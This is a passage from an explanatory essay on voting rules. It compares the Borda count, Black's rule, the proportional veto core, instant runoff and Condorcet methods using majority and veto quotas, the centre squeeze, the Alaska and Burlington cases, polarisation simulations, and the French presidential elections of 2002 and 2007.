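Copeland's rule and the Borda count elect a fourth candidate, A. A beats B by 81 to 19, C by 61 to 39, D by 78 to 22 and E by 79 to 21. A's votes in these four contests add up to a Borda score of 299 per hundred voters, and C comes next with 238. Minimax and Black's rule also elect A, the Condorcet winner.

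Borda's quota here is 60 per cent, but it elects one of the majority's candidates even though the majority is only 57 per cent of voters. A group that reaches the quota is certain to win, and a smaller group can still win if the other voters don't unite against it. Here the other voters helped the majority, because both groups outside it ranked A second.

### Majorities that Borda overrules

A second example from the same paper is less favorable to Borda. Of 100 voters, 29 rank the four candidates A, B, C, D; 28 rank them B, A, C, D; 22 rank them C, D, A, B; and 21 rank them C, D, B, A. A solid majority of 57 prefers both A and B to the others, and A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count elects C with 186 points, against 165 for A and 163 for B. C loses to both A and B by 57 to 43 but wins the count because it beats D by 100 to 0.

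A different points scale would not necessarily help, because C outscores A and B on every scale in which each step up the ballot adds points and no step adds fewer than the one below it. Kondratev and Nesterov proved that a rule that never elects a candidate beaten in this way on all such scales can't guarantee victory to every solid coalition of fewer than 2k/(3k + 1) of the voters. For two candidates this is four-sevenths (57.1 per cent), so the majority in this example is just too small. The figure approaches two-thirds as k grows.

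In Alaska's House District 6, Vance had a majority of first preferences but would have lost to Flora under the averaged Borda count, which gives half-votes for unranked candidates. Her 52.1 per cent was below the two-thirds quota that a candidate must exceed to be guaranteed victory in a three-candidate Borda count. She beat Flora head to head by 5,001 votes to 4,393, a lead of 608. But Flora had 6,896.5 votes against Bryant, compared with Vance's 6,196, so he finished 92.5 points ahead of her overall.

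Flora's voters who ranked a second candidate mostly chose Bryant over Vance, by 2,118 to 382, while Vance's mostly chose Flora over Bryant, by 735 to 318. Vance would have lost under the averaged count despite having a majority of first preferences, partly because some of her supporters ranked Flora second. A defender of Borda could say that Flora was the more widely acceptable of the two. Such a result seems to be unusual. Among 228 American elections with a first-preference majority, Fox and Bruyns found no other case in which the majority's candidate would have lost under the averaged count.

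### Choosing the majority in advance

Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan argue in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity* (2002) that points-based rules can reduce a majority's power while remaining neutral between the alternatives. By contrast, requiring a supermajority usually favours the status quo, and constitutional limits favour the minority.

How much they reduce it depends on the points. Suppose first place earns s₁ points, second place s₂ and last place sₘ. In the worst case for a majority's favourite, the whole majority ranks the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and the favourite last. Baharad and Nitzan, in *Is Majority Consistency Possible?*, compare the two candidates' totals and show that the favourite is certain to win only if the majority's share of the voters exceeds (s₁ − sₘ)/(2s₁ − s₂ − sₘ).

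This formula gives (m − 1)/m for Borda and one half for plurality. It equals one half only if second place is worth no more than last, so plurality is the only points rule that meets the majority criterion. Since plurality can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last, no points rule can meet both the majority and majority-loser criteria.

Another of Fox and Bruyns's variants gives 4, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. Its quota is 60 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for Borda, and it elects Vance.

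Baharad and Nitzan propose a rule whose quota stays the same however many candidates stand. Each voter approves one candidate, who gets p points, and rejects one or more, who each get −1. At least one other candidate must get no points. The quota is (p + 1)/(2p + 1), which is two-thirds if p is 1 and three-quarters if p is one half. They favour setting p to one half, with a single rejection per voter, because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people accept a gamble only if the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss. That seems a weak reason for an election rule, because the finding concerns how one person weighs their own gains and losses, while an election rule has to balance some people's gains against other people's losses.

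### Do Borda and Black's rule protect minorities?

So far the number of candidates has been fixed, which makes each veto quota equal to some majority quota. Kondratev and Nesterov also ask what share of voters is enough regardless of the number of candidates, and the two kinds of quota then no longer match. In this table, 100 means that no share smaller than the whole electorate is always enough.

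| Rule | Elect one favourite | Elect one of 3 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Copeland | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two-round | 50 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Plurality | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimax | 50 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Black | 50 | 100 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Proportional veto core | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Rules that make it easy for a group to elect a candidate generally also make it easy to block one. Borda, Black's rule and the proportional veto core are the exceptions because they have little majority power but fairly high veto power. Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that these three are perhaps the best at protecting minorities, and recommend Black's rule to societies that care most about that protection.

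Borda's majority power is low because lower rankings also earn points. Opponents can rank each extra candidate between their own favourite and the majority's, widening the gap by a point, while a majority voter who ranks those two first and second still separates them by only one point. Blocking is easier because a last place earns nothing. If more than half of n voters rank one of m candidates last, that candidate scores below the average of n(m − 1)/2 points, so another candidate must score higher.

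Incomplete ballots can break this guarantee. Fox and Bruyns proved that the averaged and modified Borda counts never elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last, but the untreated count can. In their example, two of five voters rank only A, two rank B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A. A wins with 9 points to B's 8 and C's 7, although three of the five put A last.

Even with complete ballots, "protecting minorities" overstates what Borda's quotas do. None is below one half, so no minority can be sure of blocking a candidate. In the 51 to 49 example, the 49 avoided A only because the 51 had ranked B second. If the 51 had ranked the candidates A, C, B, A would have won with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98, even though the minority had ranked A last. Borda makes a majority's victory less certain, so the minority's ballots can still affect the result. Instant runoff and Copeland's rule have veto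 quotas at least as low as Borda's in every column of both tables.

The case for Black's rule is weaker still, because it uses the Borda count only when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a solid majority backs several candidates. If one of them beats each of the others head-to-head, that candidate also beats every outsider and is the Condorcet winner. Black's rule can elect an outsider only when the majority's candidates tie or form a cycle. Of Fox and Bruyns's 421 American elections, 419 had a Condorcet winner, so a minority that relied on Black's rule would almost always get the same result as under any other Condorcet method.

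### Giving minorities a real veto

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981. It is the set of candidates whom no group of voters can block. A group can block a candidate if its share of the electorate is greater than 1 − s/m, where m is the total number of candidates and s is the number whom all the group's members prefer to that candidate. With five candidates, a group of more than 20 per cent of voters can block a candidate they all rank last, and a group of more than 40 per cent can block both candidates if all its members rank the same two at the bottom.

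In the five-candidate example above, 58 per cent rank D last and 42 per cent rank E last, so the core excludes both. It also excludes B, the instant-runoff winner, because 81 per cent prefer A to B and blocking a candidate in favour of a single alternative requires more than 80 per cent. That leaves A and C, which illustrates one of Kondratev and Nesterov's reservations, that the core often contains more than one candidate. The same happens in Alaska's special election, where 62,874 voters preferred both Peltola and Begich to Palin. These voters were 33.34 per cent of the electorate, just over the third needed to block her, but no group was large enough to block Peltola or Begich.

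Kondratev and Nesterov also considered the proportional veto core hard to compute, but later work has removed that difficulty. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) describes a family of voting rules, one of which yields the core. Each voter approves their first t choices and then casts t vetoes. Before each veto, any candidate with no approvals left is removed. The veto then cancels one approval of the voter's lowest-ranked remaining candidate. Raising t gives minorities more protection, because any group larger than l/t of the electorate can block its l lowest-ranked candidates. When t equals the number of candidates, the possible winners are exactly the core.

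A rule that lets a fifth of voters reject any candidate can exclude someone who would have suited nearly everyone else. When t is 1, the total distance between the voters' views and the winner's can be up to three times the total for the best candidate. With five candidates and full protection, it can be nine times the best candidate's total.

Baharad and Nitzan made a different recommendation in *The costs of implementing the majority principle* (2007). They weighed the harm of letting a majority decide everything against the harm of overruling majorities, assuming that all rankings were equally likely. When voters far outnumber candidates, the best points rule was almost always inverse plurality, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins. Under this rule, a group larger than 1/m of the voters, where m is the number of candidates, can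 always block a candidate its members all rank last.

Under inverse plurality, the candidate with the fewest last places wins, so a large group that dislikes two candidates may fail to block both. Suppose that 97 of a hundred voters rank E fourth and D last. The other three all put E first, and each puts a different one of A, B and C last. E wins with no last places, although 97 per cent of voters wanted neither D nor E. Kondratev and Nesterov found that under this rule no group short of the whole electorate can be sure of blocking two candidates. The 97 could have blocked both by dividing their last places between D and E, but they would have had to organise.

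### What the quotas leave out

Kondratev and Nesterov treat the voters' rankings as fixed and sincere, but under Borda a majority can win more easily if it coordinates. Its members can all put their favourite first and spread the other candidates evenly over the lower places, so that no rival gets many points from them. By the same arithmetic as before, the share that guarantees victory then falls from (m − 1)/m to (2m − 2)/(3m − 2). With three candidates it falls from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, and with ten from 90 to 64.3 per cent. Much of Borda's apparent protection against a large majority therefore depends on its members not coordinating.

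Changing the result may not take much organisation. Fox and Bruyns calculate that Vance would have won the averaged count if 186 of the 735 Vance supporters who ranked Flora second had ranked only Vance.

The quotas also describe the worst case, in which the coalition's support is evenly divided and everyone else is united against it. They don't measure how often anything close to this happens. Baharad and Nitzan (2010), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, point out that an all-powerful majority or an overruled one need not be a serious problem if it is rare. Which rule they prefer depends on the numbers of voters and candidates and on the weight given to each problem, and that weight is a matter of judgement.

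The quotas' effect on turnout is also unclear. Kondratev and Nesterov suggest that a low majority quota may discourage minorities from voting, because a solid majority will win whether or not they vote. A low veto quota may encourage opponents of a ruling party to vote, because they can more easily keep its candidates out. But with a fixed number of candidates, a rule with a low veto quota also has a low majority quota, so both predictions apply to the same rule.

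The quotas are of little use for choosing between instant runoff and Condorcet methods, because instant runoff, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all have quotas of one half throughout. Yet in the five-candidate example, instant runoff eliminates A first and Copeland's rule elects A. In Alaska's special election, no solid coalition had a majority, so none of these rules guaranteed anything to anyone. The choice between Peltola and Begich depended entirely on how each rule handles elections without a majority coalition.

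## What happens to a compromise candidate with few first preferences?

When there is no solid majority, instant runoff and Condorcet methods can produce different results for a candidate whom most voters find acceptable but few rank first. Edward Foley, who teaches election law at Ohio State University, gives a small example in *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy* (Social Impact Review). Blue is on the left, Red is on the right, and Purple is between them.

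| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | Blue, Purple, Red |
| 35 | Red, Purple, Blue |
| 20 | Purple, Red, Blue |
| 5 | Purple, Blue, Red |

Purple has only 25 first preferences, so instant runoff eliminates Purple first. Purple's supporters split 20 to 5 in favour of Red, who beats Blue by 55 to 45. A two-round vote also elects Red. But 60 voters prefer Purple to Blue and 65 prefer Purple to Red, so Purple is the Condorcet winner. Nobody ranks Purple last, and the Borda count elects Purple too, with 125 points to Red's 90 and Blue's 85.

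Voting theorists call this a centre squeeze. Purple loses first preferences to a rival on each side. Instant runoff never counts the 75 second preferences for Purple, because those voters' first choices, Blue and Red, both stay in until the end.

### Last place in the first count

With three candidates, a Condorcet winner and no ties, there is an exact test for when the two kinds of rule disagree. Instant runoff rejects the Condorcet winner if that candidate has the fewest first preferences, and otherwise elects them. The proof has two parts:

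1. Suppose the Condorcet winner has the fewest first preferences. Neither rival can have a majority of them, because a candidate with a majority of first preferences beats everyone head-to-head and would be the Condorcet winner instead. So the count goes on to an elimination, and the Condorcet winner goes out.
2. Suppose someone else has the fewest. Either the Condorcet winner has a majority and wins at once, or the count eliminates that other candidate. The last stage is then a pairwise contest between the Condorcet winner and one rival, which the Condorcet winner wins by definition.

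A squeezed candidate in a three-way race therefore has less than a third of first preferences. Even a candidate whom nobody ranks first can be the Condorcet winner.

With more candidates, instant runoff still eliminates any Condorcet winner who starts in last place, but it can also eliminate one who starts higher. In the earlier eleven-voter example, it eliminated D, who had no first preferences, and then the Condorcet winner, A, who had two.

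### The median voter

The squeezed candidate is usually the one in the middle, because on a left–right scale the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. It holds when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be arranged in a line so that every voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The median voter is the middle one when voters are arranged in the order of their favourites on that line.

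Foley and Maskin (2025) give the proof. If X is the median voter's favourite and Y is any candidate to the right of X, then everyone whose favourite is X or a candidate further left prefers X to Y. These voters are more than half of the electorate. The same argument works for any candidate to the left of X.

In Foley's example, 40 Blue supporters, 25 Purple supporters and 35 Red supporters sit along a line in that order, so the median voter supports Purple. With three candidates on a line, the centre candidate is the Condorcet winner whenever neither of the others has half of the first preferences. This holds whether the centre candidate has 30 per cent of first preferences or 1 per cent.

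Real ballots fit the theorem only roughly. If Peltola, Begich and Palin stand in that order from left to right, no voter in Alaska should have ranked Begich last. But Foley and Maskin point out that about 2 per cent ranked Palin first and Peltola second, and 2.5 per cent did the reverse.

A centre candidate's share of first preferences depends on where the rivals stand and how the voters are spread. In a simple model, voters are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one candidate at the midpoint and a rival at distance d on each side. If voters choose the nearest candidate, the centre candidate gets a share d of the first preferences and each rival gets (1 − d)/2. The centre candidate comes last if d is less than one third. If the rivals stand at 0.1 and 0.9, the centre candidate gets 40 per cent and each rival gets 30.

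Suppose the electorate is polarised. Only a quarter of the voters are in the middle half of the line, evenly spread, and the rest are in the outer quarters. The same rivals get 40 per cent each and the centre candidate gets 20, so instant runoff elects one of the extreme candidates.

Instant runoff can be better for moderates than plurality and still fail to elect them where the electorate is most divided. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* compares the two rules and proves that instant runoff can't elect an extreme candidate over a moderate one if voters are spread symmetrically and not too concentrated at the extremes. It also cites a 2004 result by Grofman and Feld that, with single-peaked preferences and at most four candidates, instant runoff is at least as likely as plurality to elect the median candidate. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson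 and Ganz find that polarisation could in principle help or hurt a moderate, but that under fairly general conditions it makes a moderate less likely to win under instant runoff.

### Burlington, 2009

Before Alaska, the best-known American case was the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The main candidates, from left to right, were Bob Kiss (the Progressive incumbent), Andy Montroll (a Democrat) and Kurt Wright (a Republican). Wright had about 33 per cent of first preferences, Kiss 29 and Montroll 23, with most of the rest going to an independent.

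Montroll was still third after the minor candidates were eliminated, so he was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright with 51.5 per cent of the remaining ballots. On the same ballots, Montroll would have beaten Kiss head to head by about 54 to 46 and Wright by about 56 to 44. Clelland describes this as the same failure that occurred in Alaska. Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff the next year.

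In November 2008, four months before this Burlington election, Greg Dennis, a supporter of instant runoff, called the centre squeeze "vanishingly rare in practice" in *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet* (Dennis, 2008). He listed Burlington among the places where instant runoff had elected the Condorcet winner every time. One counterexample doesn't refute the claim that the squeeze is rare, but it does show that it can happen in real elections.

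If Wright had withdrawn, the same ballots would have elected Montroll. Some critics therefore say that Wright spoiled the election, a claim that FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect* calls misleading. Wright led the first count, so he was hardly a spoiler in the usual sense of a minor candidate who draws a few votes from a stronger one. But his presence still changed the winner, which hurt many of his own voters, since far more of them ranked Montroll above Kiss than Kiss above Montroll.

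The Sightline Institute (2017), defending instant runoff, concedes that Burlington elected someone other than the Condorcet winner. It replies that approval voting and score voting can do this too, which answers advocates of those systems but not advocates of a Condorcet method. It also replies that the Condorcet winner doesn't necessarily have the most support, and this is the real disagreement between the two sides.

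### Does a winner need core support?

Many supporters of instant runoff think a winner should have core support, meaning a substantial group of voters who want that candidate most. Dennis illustrates the danger of electing a candidate who lacks it with an example of 100 voters. Of these, 49 rank the candidates A, C, B; 48 rank them B, C, A; two rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. C has only three first preferences but is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48.

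In Dennis's example, A and B are well known and have spent the campaign attacking each other, while C has said as little as possible. Voters put C second because they know nothing bad about C. In a real contest against A or B alone, C would have to take positions and might well lose, so the two victories calculated from voters' rankings could be illusory. Instant runoff prevents this by requiring candidates to attract enough first preferences to stay in the count.

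This is a good objection to C, but it has more to do with voters' ignorance than with compromise. It doesn't apply well to Begich, who had a famous name and was the first choice of more than a quarter of voters. Instant runoff also relies on second preferences, including those for candidates voters barely know, but it uses only those of eliminated candidates' supporters.

Instant runoff doesn't require a fixed minimum share of first preferences. In the earlier example with nineteen ballots, D won with 21 per cent, even though Purple lost with 25 per cent in another example. A candidate has to avoid coming last at each stage, which depends on how the other candidates divide the vote.

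Foley and Maskin's case for the Condorcet winner starts from majority rule. If anyone else wins, a majority of voters would have preferred the Condorcet winner. The majorities that prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival may consist of different people, as Begich's did, but the argument relies only on the majority that prefers the Condorcet winner to the candidate elected. In Foley's example, electing Red means siding with the 35 voters who prefer Red to Purple against the 65 who prefer Purple.

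They support this with a second example, in which 45 voters rank the candidates Red, Purple, Blue; 25 rank them Purple, Red, Blue; and 30 rank them Blue, Purple, Red. Instant runoff eliminates Purple, and Red then beats Blue by 70 to 30. Now suppose the 30 move Blue from first place to last. Every voter still ranks Purple and Red in the same order, but Purple now has 55 first preferences and wins under any reasonable rule. Foley and Maskin conclude that Purple should have won the first time as well.

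The argument uses Arrow's independence condition. An advocate of core support could reject that step and argue that Blue's 30 first preferences are evidence that those voters thought Purple a poor substitute. Even if so, they thought Red was worse, so their lack of enthusiasm for Purple hardly seems a reason to elect Red.

A better reply is that the 45 may be devoted to Red while everyone else barely cares. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, note that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility, which they measure by the total distance between the candidate and the voters. But instant runoff doesn't measure intensity either, and a first preference may be as weak as a second.

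McCune and Wilson also note, in instant runoff's favor, that with three candidates and complete, single-peaked rankings, it never elects the candidate with the most last places. In Foley's first example, 55 voters rank Blue last and 45 rank Red last. After eliminating Purple, instant runoff elects Red, the less disliked of the remaining two.

Condorcet methods also face a political objection. In a three-candidate race, a Condorcet winner who loses under instant runoff always has the fewest first preferences. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, worry that if a Condorcet method elected this person, the public would see it as giving victory to the candidate with the fewest votes. Dennis thinks this makes Condorcet methods "essentially" a political non-starter. The objection doesn't show that the Condorcet winner is the wrong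 choice, but a voting rule isn't much use if people won't accept its results.

### Proposals for public elections

Foley and Maskin have proposed several ways to bring Condorcet methods into American elections. *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (Foley, 2021) starts from the sports tournament in which every team plays every other. Candidates compete on their pairwise wins and losses, much as under Copeland's rule. Ties are broken by the total votes for and against each tied candidate across all their contests, which amounts to the Borda count when all ballots are complete.

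Writing in the *Washington Post* after Alaska's special election, Foley and Maskin suggested a smaller change, which Foley (2023) calls Total Vote Runoff and credits to his correspondence with Maskin. It works like instant runoff but eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score instead of the one with the fewest first preferences. In Foley's example, Blue goes out first with 85 points, and Purple then beats Red by 65 to 35.

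This change makes instant runoff a Condorcet method. Because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of their pairwise votes, a Condorcet winner always scores above the average when ballots are complete. The lowest score can't be above the average, so the Condorcet winner survives every elimination. The averaged Borda count also guarantees this when ballots are truncated.

In 2024, Foley and Maskin proposed dropping rankings altogether. An open primary would send three candidates to the general election, where voters would choose separately between each pair, such as Palin or Begich, Palin or Peltola, and Begich or Peltola. Officials would report the three results, with no count of first preferences. Foley and Maskin think this might break what they see as an American fixation on first choices. It would also address part of the legitimacy problem, since nobody could point to a first count in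 which the winner had come last.

*Bracket Voting* (Foley, 2026) proposes structuring four-candidate general elections like a sports tournament. Other reformers have kept the ranked ballot. *Beyond Ranked Choice Voting* (Peace, 2025) describes a campaign by the group Better Choices for a "consensus" count, which elects the candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head. Foley calls the same idea "consensus choice", with three to five candidates advancing from a primary open to all voters.

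Party primaries can remove a compromise candidate before most people vote. In *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race*, Foley applied this to the 2026 Senate race in Texas, where Ken Paxton challenged the more moderate incumbent John Cornyn for the Republican nomination. He argued that letting Cornyn into a three-way general election wouldn't be enough to elect him under instant runoff, because he would come third on first preferences and be eliminated, even if a majority preferred him to either opponent.

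Foley and Maskin make a similar argument about Ohio's 2022 Senate election, in which the retiring Republican Rob Portman did not stand. Their educated guess is that Portman would have had 16 per cent of first preferences, against 46 for the Republican JD Vance and 38 for the Democrat Tim Ryan, but would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 head to head. If candidates like Portman stay out because they expect to lose, the ballots from real elections will make the centre squeeze look rarer than it would be if they ran. This is plausible, but estimates for a campaign that never took place can't show how often it happens.

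### How far from the median?

Simulations avoid the problem of missing candidates by using hypothetical ones. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) built an electorate for each state from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 by party loyalty, with strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other and people who leaned to neither party in the middle. They then picked four voters at random as candidates, ranked them for each voter from nearest to farthest, and counted the ballots under instant runoff and a Condorcet method.

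They repeated this for every state, running 100,000 elections per state according to McCune and colleagues, or 250,000 according to Foley's summary of an earlier draft on the Election Law Blog. In every state, the Condorcet winners were on average closer to the median voter than the instant-runoff winners. The gap was widest in polarised states such as Arizona, where voters cluster at the two ends.

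Black's theorem guarantees the direction of this result. If everyone ranks all the candidates by distance, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so no rule can elect a candidate closer to the median. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of the gap, which depends on real voters behaving like the simulated ones.

In *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting*, Steven Hill, an advocate of ranked choice voting, objects that the study ignored the ballots from nearly a thousand real elections. Those ballots couldn't have been used to answer the same question, because they don't show where voters and candidates stand on a common scale. But they do show that many voters rank only one or two candidates, a behavior the simulation left out.

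McCune and colleagues put this back in. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, because a strong Democrat isn't necessarily far to the left. This gave most states three clusters of voters. To create more polarised electorates with two clusters, they moved people who had chosen "middle of the road" towards their preferred party. They then simulated 100,000 elections for each combination of state, type of electorate, number of candidates and model of voter behaviour.

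In the ideal model, everyone votes, knows where the candidates stand and ranks all of them. The other models change this as follows:

- **Truncation by distance:** with four candidates, voters leave out anyone more than 0.26 away from them. The researchers chose this cut-off so that about a third of ballots would have only one name, as in real American elections.
- **Random truncation:** 34 per cent of voters, chosen at random, rank one candidate, and another 20 per cent rank two.
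- **Abstention:** people vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- **Noise:** each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

A final model combines truncation by distance with abstention and noise. The table shows the distance between the winner and the median voter, averaged across all states, with four candidates and a polarised electorate. The gap is how much further the instant-runoff winner is from the median voter than the Condorcet winner is. The last column is for Bucklin voting, which counts first preferences, then adds second preferences and so on until a candidate has a majority.

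| Model | Condorcet | Instant runoff | Gap | Borda | Bucklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Truncation by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% | 0.157 | 0.137 |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% | 0.158 | 0.155 |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Combined | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% | 0.166 | 0.163 |

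Truncating ballots by distance nearly closes the gap, almost entirely by making Condorcet methods less moderate. The Condorcet winner moves from 0.101 to 0.144, while the instant-runoff winner barely moves.

Alaska is an exception to this pattern. In the ideal model, its instant-runoff winners were 36 per cent further from the median than its Condorcet winners (0.132 against 0.097). The gap was 23 per cent in the combined model.

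The paper has two different figures for Michigan's gap in the ideal model. One is 41 per cent, which matches the distances in the paper's own table, 0.189 and 0.134. The other is 32.2 per cent, which is the basis for the reported 75.5 per cent fall in the combined model. The second figure looks like a slip, since misreading 0.134 as 0.143 gives 32.2 per cent. With the table's distances, the gap falls from 41 to about 8 per cent, a drop of roughly 81 per cent, which slightly strengthens the paper's conclusion.

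### Why short ballots hurt the centre

In Foley's example, Purple beats Red only because Blue's supporters rank Purple above Red, and beats Blue only because Red's supporters rank Purple above Blue. If all these supporters truncate their ballots by ranking only their favourite, Purple loses to Blue by 40 to 25 and to Red by 35 to 25. Red still beats Blue by 55 to 45 with the help of Purple's voters, so Red becomes the Condorcet winner.

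Purple would stop being the Condorcet winner if just 21 of Red's 35 supporters ranked nobody else. Red would still win under instant runoff, which never used those supporters' lower preferences.

It therefore matters which voters leave candidates out. Truncation by distance mostly shortens the ballots of voters far from the centre. A centrist needs these voters' second preferences, and a polarised electorate has many such voters. Random truncation also shortens the ballots of voters near the centre, and leaves a gap of 18 per cent. McCune and colleagues don't know which is more realistic, and they point out that a strict distance cut-off may be wrong, because a voter on the far left might rank a centre-right candidate to keep someone further right from winning.

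Alaska's special election somewhat supports the idea that truncation depends on distance. Of the voters who put Palin first, 36 per cent ranked nobody else, compared with 31 per cent of Peltola's voters and 21 per cent of Begich's. Begich was still narrowly the Condorcet winner. McCune and colleagues calculate that Peltola would have replaced him as Condorcet winner if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only Palin.

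When voters behave less ideally, the Condorcet winner on the ballots may not be the candidate nearest the median, and other rules can elect more moderate winners. In the combined model with four candidates and a polarised electorate, Condorcet methods did not have the most moderate winners in any of the fifty states or the District of Columbia. Bucklin did in 29 of them, Borda in 21 and instant runoff in one, Vermont. But Borda's average lead over Condorcet is small, 0.166 against 0.173, and with truncation by distance alone it does worse than both Condorcet and instant runoff. The study also used the untreated Borda count, under which voters can gain by ranking only their favourite, so its results might not hold if voters did so.

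Two rules can elect different people even when their winners' average distances from the median are similar. In Michigan, with four candidates, three clusters of voters and the combined model, instant runoff and the Condorcet method chose different winners in about 35 per cent of elections. The average distances were nearly equal because instant runoff more often elected moderates on the left or in the centre, while the Condorcet method more often elected moderates on the right. A voter could care much more about this difference than about the average distance.

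Voters might also fill in their ballots differently under a Condorcet method. If they ranked everyone, the ideal model would be the better guide. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this, since voters have no real incentive to leave candidates out under instant runoff and many do so anyway. A Condorcet method might even lead to shorter ballots, because candidates on the wings would have a reason to ask their supporters to rank fewer candidates. Palin encouraged her supporters to rank only her, and about a third did. With Foley and Maskin's pairwise ballot, those voters could at least choose between Begich and Peltola, though some might leave that question blank too.

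## What does a second round of voting change?

Unlike instant runoff, the two-round system eliminates every candidate below second place at once, then holds a second vote open to the whole electorate. This disadvantages groups that split their votes among several candidates. People can reconsider their choice before the second round, and some second-round voters may not have voted in the first.

*A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (Bouton, 2012) cites a 1997 count in which 61 of the 91 countries that directly elected a president provided for a runoff. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) suggests that the interval between the rounds may be the main reason runoffs are so popular. Voters learn the first-round results, eliminated candidates can bargain over their support, and the finalists may adjust their platforms in return. Under instant runoff, voters rank the candidates without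 knowing which two will be left. In Alaska's special election, the number of Begich's supporters who ranked nobody else was more than twice Peltola's final lead over Palin. A second round would have given these voters another chance to choose between Peltola and Palin.

### France, 2002

Sixteen candidates stood for president in 2002. Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, sort them into five groups:

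| Group | Candidates | Share of vote (%) | Leading candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 4 | 13.8 | Laguiller, 5.7 |
| Left and greens | 4 | 29.1 | Jospin, 16.2 |
| Moderate right | 5 | 33.7 | Chirac, 19.9 |
| Extreme right | 2 | 19.2 | Le Pen, 16.9 |
| Hunters' party | 1 | 4.2 | Saint-Josse, 4.2 |

Almost everyone had expected the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to face the incumbent president, Jacques Chirac, in the second round. But Jospin finished 194,600 votes behind Jean-Marie Le Pen, out of 28.5 million, according to the official results reprinted in Lutte de Classe's *Election présidentielle 21 avril et 5 mai 2002*. The eight candidates of the left won 42.9 per cent between them, and none reached the second round. Even if all their voters had formed a solid coalition, they would have fallen short of the k/(k + 2) quota, which is 80 per cent for eight candidates.

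Christiane Taubira, a minor left-wing candidate, won 2.3 per cent of the vote. If three in ten of her voters had chosen Jospin instead, he would have overtaken Le Pen. According to Balinski and Laraki, she had offered to withdraw if the Socialists covered her expenses, but the party refused.

Instant runoff would almost certainly have kept Jospin in longer than the two-round system did, and would probably have produced a final between him and Chirac. Le Pen would have had 19.2 per cent if he had gained all the votes of the other extreme-right candidate. Jospin could have passed that with about one in nine of the votes for the other seven left-wing candidates, plus enough to match anything Le Pen gained elsewhere. It is much less clear whether Jospin would then have beaten Chirac. In the last eleven polls by the firm Sofres, Jospin led Chirac in seven, trailed him in two and tied with him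 in two, one of them on the eve of the vote.

### France, 2007

Five years later, the centrist François Bayrou finished third and missed the second round. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Déclaration du 25 avril 2007* (2007), the official statement of the first-round results, gives Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, 11,448,663 votes (31.2 per cent), the Socialist Ségolène Royal 9,500,112 (25.9 per cent) and Bayrou 6,820,119 (18.6 per cent). Sarkozy won the second round with 53.1 per cent.

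Polls by the firm IFOP and a field experiment in the northern town of Faches-Thumesnil suggested that Bayrou would have beaten either finalist. Farvaque, Jayet and Ragot (2009) describe the experiment in *A "winner" under any voting rule*.

| Contest | IFOP poll, 19 April (%) | Faches-Thumesnil ballots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayrou against Sarkozy | 55–45 | 52–48 |
| Bayrou against Royal | 58–42 | 60–40 |
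| Sarkozy against Royal | 51–49 | 54–46 |

The experiment took place on the day of the first round, next to the official polling stations in two of the town's eleven voting districts. After voting officially, 960 people ranked the twelve candidates, and 893 of their ballots were valid. Bayrou won all eleven of his pairwise contests, but instant runoff elected Sarkozy.

In the experiment, Bayrou started with 21.2 per cent to Royal's 22.3. As the smaller parties' candidates dropped out, more of their votes went to Royal than to him, and with three candidates left she led him by 32 per cent to 27.5. Bayrou was then eliminated, and Sarkozy beat Royal. Gradual elimination would have helped Jospin gather the left's votes in 2002, but it did not help Bayrou. It combines votes that were split among candidates from the same camp, and a centrist may have no such candidates to gain votes from.

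Farvaque and colleagues also tried Coombs' rule, which works like instant runoff except that it eliminates the candidate whom the most voters rank last. They counted unranked candidates as ranked last. The rule eliminated Le Pen first, and Bayrou won with 52 per cent against Sarkozy. But the voters had expected an instant-runoff count and might have ranked the candidates differently under Coombs' rule.

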